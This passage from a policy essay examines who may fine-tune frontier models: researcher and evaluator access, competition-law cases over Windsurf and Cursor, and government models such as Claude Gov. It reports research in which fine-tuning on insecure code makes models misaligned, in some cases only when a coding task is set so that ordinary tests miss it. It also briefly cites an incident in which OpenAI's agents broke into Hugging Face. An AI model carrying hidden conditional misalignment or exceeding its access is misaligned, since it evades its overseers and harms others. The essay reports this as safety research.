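The essay may also be too optimistic about what researchers can do by using models without fine-tuning them. A safety group with an unusual dataset could need fine-tuning as much as Mo and colleagues did for their warranty claims, and a developer might have little interest in training on that dataset.

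The commenter expected access to get easier because, as models become more dangerous, developers will want to rely less on trusting their employees and will build fine-tuning services that are hard to misuse even from inside the company. Letting some outsiders use these services would then add little risk, especially if there were only a fifth as many outsiders as employees. That is plausible, but a developer could still keep such a service to itself, since outsiders could learn its trade secrets or take up its staff's time.

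Participants in a related discussion also disagreed about cost. Some thought that fine-tuning a new model could be very expensive, and that developers might not have a cheap way to do it even internally for some time. Others doubted this, because developers already run many fine-tuning experiments for their own safety work. If developers charged outsiders for the computing, a well-funded safety group could pay, but a doctoral student might not be able to.

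### What the existing remedies cover

Researcher access programs mostly make existing services cheaper. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) found that many developers offered fine-tuning through their APIs, so researchers could often pay for it with credits. Credits are worth much less to researchers who need fine-tuning once it is no longer for sale, and neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's program promises a private alternative.

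The European Union's code of practice gives outside evaluators a stronger claim. Developers that sign it commit to giving them "appropriate" access, but it doesn't spell out what that means. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three levels:

- At Access Level 1, evaluators can send prompts, read the model's reasoning and test versions without the usual refusals. They can't fine-tune.
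- Access Level 2 adds fine-tuning on any data the evaluators choose, without the developer's filters.
- Access Level 3 adds a full view of the model's internals and lets evaluators define what the training rewards or penalises.

Charnock and colleagues read the code as requiring at least the first level, so a developer could meet the minimum without letting evaluators fine-tune anything. They consider the second level "clearly within reach" because the developer can keep the weights on its own servers and bind evaluators with confidentiality agreements. They concede that fine-tuning would teach evaluators about harmful capabilities and ways around safeguards, and that this knowledge could help attackers if it leaked.

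Closing a public fine-tuning service may weaken evaluators' case for access. The AI Evaluator Forum, which sets standards for outside testing, recommends fine-tuning access for evaluators where users can fine-tune the model, according to Charnock and colleagues. If users can't, that recommendation no longer applies. But fine-tuning can also bring out dangerous abilities that prompts miss, which gives evaluators another reason to use it.

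Even generous evaluator access wouldn't replace academic research. Evaluators test for specific dangers, usually in a hurry before a release. The code suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations, but according to Charnock and colleagues, outside evaluators had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The developer may also limit the questions. Goyal and colleagues describe the only outside investigation of the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices to answer seven agreed questions. They couldn't send prompts to the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. That investigation didn't involve fine-tuning, but similar terms would probably be unworkable for an academic who wanted to train a model on thousands of flawed answers and publish the results, whatever they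 were.

A legal safe harbour is a promise not to punish researchers who test a system in good faith. Mozilla found in 2024 that developers could suspend researchers' accounts for such testing, that few had an adequate appeals process, and that the safe harbours they offered might not remove the legal risk. Developers may have improved their terms since. A safe harbour would be valuable for research on emergent misalignment, because a file of 6,000 insecure programs looks much like an attack. But it only protects researchers who already have access, and it doesn't oblige a developer to let anyone fine-tune.

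Publicly funded computing could let a university train the largest open-weight models, which would have helped Bucknall and Trager's interviewee, but it can't supply the weights of a closed model.

Bucknall and Trager's proposal comes closest to filling the gap. They want developers to offer a separate research API that includes at least supervised fine-tuning, with more flexible training for researchers who have earned more trust. A board independent of the developer's research could decide which projects qualify. This would still be a trusted-customer tier, but admission would depend on applicants' projects and security instead of how much they spend. Bucknall and Trager admit that someone would have to decide what counts as research and set fair criteria for each level of access.

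The technology for such a service already exists for open-weight models. Costa and Vicente trained their Qwen models through Tinker, a service from Thinking Machines. *The Thinking Machines Tinker API is good news for AI control* argues that Tinker's design allows many kinds of research without direct access to the model. A closed developer could in principle offer something similar without releasing its weights, though it would need stricter checks on what people trained.

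### Whether open-weight models are enough

Researchers can also examine the internals of open-weight models, which OpenAI's service never allowed. If findings from these models apply to closed ones, research loses much less when fine-tuning of closed models is restricted.

Some findings do carry over from one model to another. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3.1 on a mix of insecure code and helpful, harmless answers. The model then seemed safe on ordinary questions but gave misaligned answers when its instructions set up a coding task, and did so more often when the share of insecure code was higher. The pattern matched results from GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. This result is useful for developers because a provider that tests fine-tuned models only with ordinary questions could miss the problem.

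Explanations have also carried over from GPT-4o to other models. After OpenAI's staff found the toxic persona feature in GPT-4o, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* found that bad training data strengthened features for sarcasm, manipulation and role-play in all four models it studied. These features aren't identical to OpenAI's, but they fit the idea that training on bad data makes a model play a nastier character.

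Other explanations remain untested on closed models. Costa and Vicente propose that harmful training also damages a model's ability to keep characters distinct. They had models answer a moral questionnaire while playing 100 characters. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code raised the share of its answers at either end of the scale from 19% to 73%. Fine-tuning it on secure code raised the share to 48%, so part of the change comes from fine-tuning in general. All four models showed this behaviour, but Costa and Vicente could look for the internal damage only in Qwen3.

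*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff et al., 2026) reports that a model's activations before fine-tuning can help predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions will be afterwards. A provider might be able to use this to warn customers, but only the provider could test whether it works on a closed model.

The size of the effect is the hardest result to carry over to other models. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tested eight open-weight models and found that their susceptibility spanned almost its whole scale. The two newest were the least susceptible, and Qwen3.8-27B barely changed, but newer models weren't consistently safer across the group. Schreiber and Goldstein, by contrast, found that larger models were more susceptible and that models that started out better aligned deteriorated more.

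These results give conflicting predictions for a model like GPT-6. It is new, which suggests that training on insecure code might hardly affect it. It is presumably also very large and already well aligned, which suggests that the effect could be severe. More experiments on open-weight models could narrow this down, particularly experiments on the largest ones, which are expensive to train. But someone would still have to fine-tune GPT-6 to find out which prediction is right.

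Until 2026, outsiders could make that kind of check themselves. Researchers have evidence that DeepSeek is a reasonable stand-in for GPT-4.1 because they could fine-tune both. They have no such evidence for any OpenAI model released since, so each new generation makes it riskier to assume that open-weight models behave the same way. OpenAI could reduce this problem without reopening its fine-tuning service to everyone if it accepted a few training files from outside researchers, fine-tuned its current model on them, and let the researchers query the resulting model.

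## When a developer refuses a competitor: Windsurf, Cursor and competition law

Unlike an academic who fine-tunes a model on insecure code, a company that sells a competing product might take customers from the model's developer. In 2025 Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude, and in 2026 OpenAI announced that it would cut off Cursor, in both cases mainly because of who was acquiring the coding tool. These disputes were about using models rather than fine-tuning them, but a developer could refuse a fine-tuning customer for the same reason. Competition law forbids such refusals only in some cases.

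### Anthropic and Windsurf

Windsurf is a program for writing software with AI models, including Claude. In spring 2025 the press reported that OpenAI planned to buy it for about $3 billion. In early June, Anthropic gave Windsurf less than a week's notice that it was cutting nearly all the Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet capacity it supplied directly, according to the *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (Cognition, 2025), which Windsurf published before Cognition bought it. Windsurf could get some Claude capacity from other providers, but not enough for its users. According to The American Bazaar, Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, wrote that the company had wanted to pay Anthropic "for the full capacity".

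Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, confirmed that the reported takeover was the main reason. "I think it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI," he said, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). He also mentioned a shortage of computing capacity. But Techzine's *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic* (2025) pointed out that nobody had confirmed the purchase and that Windsurf was still independent as far as the public knew. Anthropic was therefore refusing a customer because OpenAI might come to own it.

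The OpenAI deal collapsed in July, and Cognition bought Windsurf instead. Two days after Cognition announced the purchase, Windsurf's paying users had direct access to the newer Claude Sonnet 4. The shortage may have been real, but the quick return of access supports Kaplan's account that the prospective owner mattered more.

### OpenAI and Cursor

Cursor is another AI coding tool. SpaceX, which had earlier absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. SpaceX and Cursor were already developing a model together, according to a SpaceX statement quoted by Fortune (2026), so Cursor was becoming a competitor of OpenAI as well as a customer.

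Two weeks after the purchase, OpenAI announced that it would end its contract to supply models to Cursor, and proposed 12 November as the last day. OpenAI said in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it couldn't be confident SpaceX would keep to OpenAI's terms of service, because Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought it, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. The Cursor contract allowed OpenAI to cancel within a limited time after a change of owner. OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract allowed, but said it would not supply future models, such as Astra, during that period.

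Michael Truell, a co-founder of Cursor, replied that OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of Cursor's user traffic. He said Cursor had trusted OpenAI's platform to be "neutral infrastructure", according to The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models* (2026). OpenAI sells its own coding tool, Codex. The research firm IDC argued in *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) that OpenAI's decision turned access to models into "a competitive instrument".

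On 12 November, OpenAI extended Cursor's access without setting a new deadline instead of cutting it off, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December, it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had just changed Cursor's name to Grok Build. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* that the tool now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra.

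OpenAI credited technical progress by both companies and said the agreement included stronger protections for its models and their outputs, but it didn't describe those protections. Neither company disclosed the financial terms, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). Clubic repeats unconfirmed speculation from TechCrunch that OpenAI may have wanted more revenue before going public and that SpaceX may have hoped to rent it data centres.

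The history OpenAI cited in August had not changed by December, so it can't alone have made a contract impossible. Perhaps the new protections do make copying harder, and OpenAI had to threaten a cutoff to get them. Either way, SpaceX was in a good position to negotiate, with a market value of $2.64 trillion in June and three months to reach a deal. A start-up that lost OpenAI's trust probably couldn't expect the same effort.

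### How a cutoff would affect a fine-tuned model

Developers who used OpenAI's models in Cursor could still have reached them by entering their own OpenAI API keys, the codes that identify a paying customer, or by installing OpenAI's Codex extension. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026), a key wouldn't have worked with some features, such as autocomplete and background agents, and users would have paid for it separately. Windsurf's users could also reach Claude 4 with their own keys, an Anthropic spokesman told TechCrunch.

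These workarounds depend on every customer using the same model. If Cursor had fine-tuned GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's service, the fine-tuned model would have existed only in Cursor's account, and users could not have reached it with their personal keys. Another cloud company would have had only the original model, without Cursor's training.

Switching from a fine-tuned model would also take longer. Most code only needs a new model name to switch between ordinary models, according to TecAdmin, but Windsurf could hardly have retrained a fine-tuned model in less than a week.

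Fine-tuning also gives the developer information about a possible competitor. A coding company might upload thousands of examples of its best solutions, along with a grader that shows what the company considers good code. Contracts usually restrict how the developer may use this data, but the customer still has to trust a company that sells a rival tool.

Cursor had partly protected itself by building its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. OpenAI could not withdraw access to Kimi K2.5. But Cursor has told US congressional committees that it will explore phasing out Chinese models, according to a CNBC report relayed by UA.News' *Cursor considers phasing out Chinese AI models*.

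### Clauses against competing models

OpenAI's case against Musk's companies rested partly on a clause that bars customers from using a model's outputs to develop AI models that compete with the developer's. Most large developers use some form of this clause, and OpenAI says xAI's own terms are similar. The clause is meant to stop distillation, a kind of copying that Anthropic's ownership rule also targets.

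OpenAI's 2025 business terms made two exceptions. Customers could use outputs to fine-tune models that OpenAI provided, and to build models that mainly sort or classify data, as long as they didn't offer those models to others. An insurer could therefore have GPT-4.1 write sample explanations of claims and use them to fine-tune GPT-4.1 mini on OpenAI's service.

The position is less clear if the insurer uses the same explanations to train an open-weight model. That model would write text, so the exception for classifiers wouldn't cover it. The insurer could argue that a model for explaining car repairs doesn't compete with anything OpenAI sells, and it would probably be right for now. But OpenAI has released specialised versions of its models for law and healthcare. If a legal software company trained its own model on OpenAI's outputs in 2025, that model might compete with an OpenAI product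 in 2026 even if the company had changed nothing.

This is awkward for customers who are losing their fine-tuned models in January. An easy way to save a model's behaviour is to collect thousands of its answers and train an open-weight model on them. The clause forbids this if the new model would compete with OpenAI, even though the customer paid for the training that shaped those answers. The clause doesn't cover examples the customer wrote.

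Anthropic's clause is broader, since it covers competing products and services as well as competing models. In August 2025, Anthropic used its terms to withdraw OpenAI's access to Claude after learning that OpenAI's staff were using Anthropic's coding tools, according to Wired. Anthropic said it would still allow safety testing and performance comparisons.

A developer has a good reason to forbid copying, because it paid for the original training. But a ban on all competing products protects the developer from much more than copying. If such a ban applied to fine-tuning customers, a developer could accept a small company as a customer and end its access once the company's product became a serious rival.

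### When US law forbids a refusal

American law lets a business choose its customers unless it aims to create or maintain a monopoly, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Colgate* (1919). Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the main US competition statute, forbids monopolising a market, but courts rarely find that a refusal to sell violates it.

Suppose a company called Alder, with twelve employees, sells software that checks warranty claims. It applies to fine-tune a developer's strongest model. The developer refuses Alder but approves its competitor Brandt, which has 3,000 employees and much the same data.

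Alder would first have to show that the developer has monopoly power, or is dangerously close to it. Courts usually expect a market share well above half, and often about 70%. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell frontier models, so Alder would need to define a narrower market, such as fine-tuning of the strongest closed models, where one company might be almost the only seller. The developer would answer that Alder could instead fine-tune Amazon's Nova or an open-weight model, or write better prompts. OpenAI's claim that newer models have reduced the need for fine-tuning would support that answer.

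If Alder got past this step, it would rely on *Aspen Skiing* (1985). One company owned three of the four ski areas in Aspen, Colorado, and a competitor owned the fourth. For years they sold a joint ticket for all four. The larger company ended the arrangement and then refused to sell its competitor lift tickets even at the full retail price. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the larger company because it had given up sales and annoyed its own customers without a convincing business reason, apparently to weaken a smaller rival.

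In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Court placed *Aspen Skiing* at or near the outer limit of liability for monopolisation. A customer of a rival phone company accused Verizon of giving rivals poor access to its network, which a telecommunications statute required it to share. The Court rejected the monopolisation claim. Verizon had never chosen to sell this access, so its reluctance didn't suggest that it was sacrificing profit to hurt a rival. The Court also warned that forced sharing could discourage companies from investing, and that judges are poorly placed to set prices and terms.

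Since then, some appeals courts have required the refused company to show that the two companies had an earlier, voluntary business relationship, and that the other company gave up short-term profit in a way that makes sense only as a means of harming competition. Alder would fail this test if it had never been a customer. If it had fine-tuned the developer's models for two years and offered to pay the same price as Brandt, its case would look more like *Aspen Skiing*.

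Alder would still have to explain what the developer gains. A developer that sells no claims software can't monopolise that market by weakening Alder, and American law doesn't generally require a supplier to treat two customers equally. If the developer does sell claims software, it has a motive to refuse Alder. But its approval of Brandt is hard to explain, because Brandt is the more dangerous competitor.

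Windsurf's situation was closer to the facts of *Aspen Skiing* than Alder's is, because Windsurf was an existing customer and offered to pay for everything it used. But Anthropic had strong competitors and, if computing capacity was short, could sell Windsurf's share to someone else without losing anything. Cursor would also have had trouble making a case, since OpenAI's models handled so little of its traffic.

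### The European rules

EU law gives Alder a somewhat better chance. Article 102 of the EU treaty forbids a dominant company from abusing its position, and a company with more than 50% of a market is normally presumed dominant. Alder would still have to define a market in which the developer has such a share.

The older test for refusals comes from *Bronner* (1998). Oscar Bronner published a small Austrian newspaper and wanted a much larger publisher, Mediaprint, to include it in its home-delivery service for a reasonable fee. Mediaprint already delivered one newspaper from another publisher, which had also hired it for printing and other distribution. The EU's Court of Justice said a refusal would be an abuse only if it met all of these conditions:

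- The refusal was likely to eliminate all competition from the company that asked.
- The refusal had no objective justification.
- The service was indispensable to that company, with no actual or potential substitute.

A substitute, such as delivery by post or sale in shops, counts even if it is worse. Bronner would also have had to show that a second delivery network wasn't viable even for newspapers with a circulation as large as Mediaprint's, so it wasn't enough to show that his own newspaper was too small to pay for one.

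Alder would almost certainly fail this test, because it can train an open-weight model and probably stay in business even if the result is less accurate. It also can't argue that it is too small to build a frontier model, because several larger companies have built them.

In February 2025 the Court relaxed the test in a case about Android Auto, Google's system for using phone apps on a car's screen. The energy company Enel X had an app for finding and booking charging points for electric cars. Google refused to make the app work with Android Auto, which at the time supported mainly media and messaging apps. Italy's competition authority fined Google about €102 million for the refusal.

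The Court held that an app maker doesn't have to prove a platform indispensable if the dominant company developed it for other businesses' use as well as its own. Refusing access can then be an abuse if the platform would make the app more attractive to consumers and the refusal can harm competition. It didn't matter that drivers could still use Enel X's app on their phones.

This reasoning would help Alder. Developers built their APIs for other businesses to use, and fine-tuning can make Alder's software more accurate even though it isn't essential. The developer might reply that it designed its fine-tuning service only for selected partners. But Google had opened Android Auto only to some kinds of app, and the Court held that the lack of a template for electric-car charging apps did not by itself justify a refusal. Google might have to create one within a reasonable time, and could ask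 for a fair contribution to the cost.

But Enel X wanted its app to work with Google's system, while Alder wants to change the developer's model. A court might decide that the two cases are too different, particularly if the service requires the developer to train and host a separate version. Alder would also have to show harm to competition, which is harder if the developer doesn't sell claims software.

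Article 102 also forbids a dominant company from putting some customers at a competitive disadvantage by giving them worse terms for equivalent transactions. This rule fits Alder's complaint about Brandt better than the law on refusals does. But in *MEO* (2018), the Court said a disadvantage isn't enough unless the difference in terms can distort competition between the customers. It added that a dominant supplier that doesn't compete with its customers generally has no interest in driving one of them out of the market. Alder would have to show how much fine-tuning improves Brandt's product. The developer could argue that the two applications weren't equivalent because Brandt had better security.

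Even a strong case could take too long. Enel X asked Google for access in 2018, the Italian authority decided the case in 2021, and the Court gave its judgment in 2025. The version of GPT-5 that Microsoft's invited customers can fine-tune will be retired after only about 18 months. Unless an authority ordered temporary access, the model could be gone before Alder won the right to fine-tune it.

### When safety justifies a refusal

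Courts in the United States and the EU consider a company's reasons for refusing. Under the Android Auto judgment, a dominant company may refuse access if granting it would endanger the platform's integrity or security, or would be technically impossible. A developer could cite integrity or security to defend refusing fine-tuning access, since training can remove a model's safeguards and the developer then has to host the modified model.

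The company needs evidence, though. In the *Hilti* case (1991), the nail-gun maker Hilti said it had blocked rival nails because they were unsafe. An EU court replied that enforcing product safety laws is the authorities' job, and that a dominant company shouldn't act on its own to eliminate products it considers dangerous. Hilti hadn't complained to the British authorities about the nails, which weakened its claim.

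A developer is in a better position than Hilti because it would be protecting its own service rather than policing someone else's product. If Alder failed an identity check or refused to let the developer test its model, the developer would have a good justification. But if the developer had found nothing wrong with Alder and was training Brandt's model on the same kind of claims, it would have to explain why only Alder was dangerous, and it couldn't do that by pointing to the size of Brandt's contract.

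OpenAI's stated reason for leaving Cursor would probably hold up fairly well under this approach, because a record of broken contracts is specific evidence, even though it concerned other companies under the same owner. Kaplan's comment about Windsurf would cause more trouble for a dominant company, because not wanting to supply a competitor is the motive that the law on refusals addresses. Anthropic could state that motive openly because it was probably not dominant. If it had been, it would have had to rely on the shortage of computing capacity instead.

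### When developers agree on whom to exclude

A developer has a great deal of freedom to choose whom to refuse when it decides alone, but much less if it agrees with competitors on whom to refuse. Section 1 of the Sherman Act and Article 101 of the EU treaty forbid agreements that restrict competition, and Alder wouldn't have to show that any one developer was a monopolist.

*Klor's* (1959) involved a small appliance shop in San Francisco next door to a branch of a department store chain. The shop's owner said the chain had used its buying power to get manufacturers and distributors to agree not to supply the shop, or to supply it only on worse terms. The defendants answered that customers could still buy appliances from hundreds of other shops nearby. The Supreme Court ruled that such an agreement would be illegal even if the victim was so small that its closure made little difference to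 the economy.

Alder would have a similar case if Brandt persuaded three developers to agree to turn it away, but not if each developer refused independently for the same sort of reason. In later cases, the Court has condemned boycotts automatically only in some circumstances, such as when the boycotting companies control something their victim needs to compete. Otherwise, judges weigh the agreement's benefits against its harm.

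Developers might say they were cooperating for safety. The Supreme Court heard a similar argument in *Professional Engineers* (1978). An engineers' association had banned its members from competing on price, saying that price competition would lead to cheap, dangerous buildings. The Court refused to consider whether competition itself was bad for safety, because Congress had already chosen competition. In the EU, an agreement can be exempt if the companies prove that it has real benefits that consumers share, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves enough of it in place.

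This doesn't prevent developers from working together on security. In 2014 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise competition concerns. Developers could therefore tell each other how an attacker hid harmful examples in a training file. The common scale for jailbreak severity that Anthropic has promised should also be fairly safe, as long as each company decides for itself how to respond to a score.

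A shared list of banned customers would be riskier. It could stop an attacker from moving to another developer after failing a check, but if every developer promised to refuse anyone on the list, one mistake would shut Alder out of all their services. The developers could lower the legal risk by listing only confirmed attacks, leaving out customers' business plans and letting each developer decide whether to act on the list. Alder would also need a way to get an error corrected, which competition law doesn't reliably provide.

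### What competition authorities have found

Competition authorities have mostly studied the companies behind the models rather than individual refusals. In January 2025, FTC staff published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's separate partnerships with Anthropic. The cloud companies received financial rights and, in some cases, a degree of control or exclusivity. The developers committed to spend much of the investment on their partners' computing services. The staff warned that such deals could limit other companies' access to computing power and engineers, make it harder for the developers to switch partners, and give the cloud companies sensitive information that their rivals lack. The report did not conclude that anyone had broken the law.

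These partnerships make Alder's alternatives look better than they are. If OpenAI turns Alder down and Microsoft doesn't invite it, Alder has been refused twice, but both refusals concern OpenAI's models and come from companies with a financial relationship. Still, a partnership can give customers a second way to get access, as Microsoft's GPT-5 invitations do.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) began studying foundation models, the large general-purpose models that companies adapt for particular tasks, in 2023. In an April 2024 update, it counted more than 90 partnerships and investments involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon or Nvidia. It worried that companies controlling important inputs might restrict access to protect themselves from competition. Its principles call for fair dealing and continuing access to those inputs without undue restrictions, but they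 don't give Alder any rights. In March 2025, the CMA decided that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI didn't qualify for investigation as a merger.

Since January 2025, the CMA has had a stronger power to designate a company as having "strategic market status" in a digital activity and then impose rules on it, including on fair terms. Its first designations, in October 2025, covered Google's search engine and Apple's and Google's mobile platforms. A similar designation for foundation models could let the CMA require a developer to publish its admission criteria without first proving an abuse.

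In the closest active dispute about AI and access, Meta changed its terms to keep competing general-purpose chatbots off WhatsApp. Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the terms in December 2025, about five months after opening its case, and the European Commission told Meta in February 2026 that it intended to impose temporary measures too. Those chatbot companies already have models and want to reach WhatsApp's users, whereas Alder wants to train the model. But the Italian order shows that an authority can act within months when it thinks a delay would do lasting damage.

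No competition authority appears to have ruled on a developer's refusal to let a customer use or fine-tune a model. Neither Windsurf nor Cursor is known to have brought a competition case, and both regained or kept their access through business deals. Alder has nothing comparable to offer and would probably have to find another model long before a court heard its case.

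## Governments and defence agencies as favoured customers

The US Department of Defense has far more to offer a developer than a twelve-person company like Alder does. Developers make special versions of their models for national security agencies, relax some of their rules and tell officials about new models early. The department, which now calls itself the Department of War, can also seriously harm a developer if the two can't agree on terms, as happened with Anthropic in 2026.

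### OpenAI for Government

OpenAI (2025) launched OpenAI for Government on 16 June to bring its work for American public bodies into one program. The program offered federal, state and local governments its most capable models in secure environments, practical support and advance information about upcoming releases. It also offered "custom models for national security", but only on a limited basis.

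The first contract was a pilot for the Defense Department, which could spend up to $200 million on it. OpenAI's examples of uses were mostly administrative, such as improving how service members and their families get health care, but they also included defence against cyberattacks. All uses had to follow OpenAI's usage policies.

OpenAI didn't say what the customization involved, how it would choose the agencies, or whether the pilot included a custom model. Customization could mean fine-tuning a model on an agency's documents, training it to refuse less, or just connecting a standard model to the agency's data.

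In June 2025, agencies may have received little that companies couldn't also get. Any verified organisation could fine-tune o4-mini, and OpenAI's consulting service, which reportedly had a $10 million minimum, had a commercial client as well as the Defense Department. But OpenAI has since begun closing its public fine-tuning service. If it still trains models for agencies, they have something that small customers can no longer buy.

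### How Claude Gov differs from Claude

Claude Gov is a set of models that Anthropic built only for US national security agencies working in classified environments. According to Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers*, the models refuse less often when handling classified information, understand intelligence and defence documents better, are more proficient in languages and dialects that matter to these agencies, and interpret cybersecurity data better. Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025) cites a person familiar with the product who said the models could run in top-secret environments.

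Anthropic said it had tested Claude Gov as rigorously as its other models. It didn't explain how it adapted the Claude Gov models, but teaching a model a dialect with a prompt would be hard, so Anthropic probably trained them further. Ordinary customers have no public way to fine-tune a recent Claude model.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the commercial version of Claude has safeguards that look for harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov's safeguard only records risk scores for prompts. It can't affect what the model does, and Anthropic can't see the scores.

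The usage policy was looser too. By January 2026 it allowed Pentagon users to analyse foreign intelligence, carry out offensive cyber operations and collect some kinds of intelligence. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but these limits were only contractual, because Anthropic couldn't enforce them technically or see how the department was using the model.

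Developers often justify vetting by saying they can monitor the customers they approve. But Anthropic monitors the government's use of Claude Gov less than it monitors an insurer's use of its models, even though the government can wage war. The government vetted Anthropic thoroughly, taking 18 months to grant it security clearance for top-secret projects.

In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the government and outside partners to make the model usable for the agency's mission. This seems a sensible way to treat a public health agency. A university laboratory studying the same diseases might have met the same refusals, but it would probably have had more trouble getting an exception from Anthropic.

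### Other contracts and training on classified data

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. It also had deals with Google and xAI, but Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, didn't define how the deals would support its new AI strategy, according to an article on George Washington University's national security media site. *Pentagon Reaches AI Deals For Classified Network Use* (Setty, 2026) reported that in May 2026 the department announced agreements to put systems from companies including Google, Nvidia and SpaceX on its classified networks. Permission to run a model on a classified network doesn't imply that anyone has customized it.

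A plan that became public in March 2026 was more clearly about fine-tuning. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* describes how companies such as OpenAI or xAI would train copies of their models on military data in accredited data centres. The Pentagon would still own the data, and company employees would need security clearance to access it. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* says this would produce separate models for military use.

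Until then, models could read classified documents but not be trained on them. The Pentagon may want to train models on them for a similar reason to Mo and colleagues, who had far too many warranty claims to fit in a prompt. An intelligence agency might have millions of old reports that could teach a model to interpret new ones.

But training a model on classified data would also embed sensitive intelligence in its weights, as OODA Loop's *The Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data* notes in summarising a report by MIT Technology Review. An analyst cleared for one programme might then get the model to reveal secrets from another. The Pentagon would probably have to guard the model as closely as the data it was trained on. These articles describe plans, so they aren't evidence that any company has trained such a model.

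### Why critics object

Critics object when developers give security agencies custom models with looser restrictions, because a badly fine-tuned model might lead an agency to put an innocent person under surveillance or bomb the wrong building. Such mistakes would do more harm than an insurer's model rejecting valid warranty claims. The agencies' work is also secret, so people harmed by a mistake may never learn that a model was involved.

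Outside researchers can't test these models, and they can't learn enough from testing the public versions. Claude Gov refuses in different situations than Claude does, and when a model refuses is one of the things a safety researcher would want to measure. Training on intelligence reports could also have side effects that appear only in intelligence work, much as the DeepSeek model trained partly on insecure code seemed safe until its instructions set up a coding task.

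The Pentagon and cloud providers test each new Claude model before the department uses it. They give the model prompts that imitate real work, then compare its behaviour with earlier results and with people's answers. Anthropic doesn't carry out or supervise these tests, and it can't see the department's prompts afterwards. It may therefore learn about a dangerous failure only if the department reports it.

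RUSI objects more broadly that a small group of people increasingly decides who may use frontier models, on terms that outsiders can't see. Its main example is a June 2026 US executive order that provides for developers to let the government preview some models before any other trusted partner. A classified threshold determines which models qualify. The preview is voluntary, but RUSI points out that a good relationship with the government can help a developer win contracts, which gives it a commercial reason to agree. RUSI accepts that government access can be legitimate.

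### Why an agency might need its own model

A government agency may be legally allowed to do things that a private customer is not. A criminal and a military cyber unit could type the same request for help breaking into a foreign server. The developer should refuse the criminal, but the military unit may be acting under lawful orders. Giving both the same model would either help the criminal or obstruct the unit, so it makes sense for the developer to consider who the customer is.

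Public bodies also face more oversight from courts and legislatures than most companies do, but this oversight has gaps. When the Pentagon declared Anthropic a security risk in March 2026, it had to notify congressional committees, but its letters didn't describe what less drastic measures it had considered. A lawsuit later forced it to produce its internal records, but Anthropic knew it had been harmed and could afford lawyers. Someone whom a secret model wrongly flags as a threat may neither know about it nor be able to afford a lawyer.

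Secrecy is a good reason to run models on separate computers, because an agency can't send classified reports to a public service. It also explains some of the looser restrictions, since a commercial model might refuse to discuss a document marked "secret" because it looks leaked, making the model useless to an analyst cleared to read it. But some independent testing is still possible. A developer could let researchers with security clearance examine a custom model, or publish tests of a version not yet trained on classified data.

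Defenders also need early access to strong models to fix weaknesses before attackers find them. In April 2026, after briefing senior officials, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations its Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity. Some participants in the pilot reported at least 129,000 verified software vulnerabilities between April and July, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). The consultancy Booz Allen said one analyst had used Mythos to review eight working systems in 12 days, a job that previously took a larger team several months.

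The participants reported these figures, and Anthropic didn't publish how serious the flaws were or how many had been fixed. Even so, early access appears to have been useful. By December, Anthropic had opened a newer version, Mythos 5.2, to American public-sector cybersecurity teams that passed its checks, through a part of Amazon's cloud reserved for government work.

Mythos is evidence about early access to use a model, not to fine-tune it, and a defender may be able to find most flaws without fine-tuning. The argument supports giving priority to defenders, public or private, but it doesn't support giving the military a custom model for every purpose.

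### The Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses"

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions so that the department and its contractors could use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but insisted on keeping the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

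Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he was concerned that existing laws weren't written for what AI makes possible. An agency might lawfully hold many scattered records about each citizen, and with a model it could perhaps piece them together for a whole population, which its staff could never have done. Amodei also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

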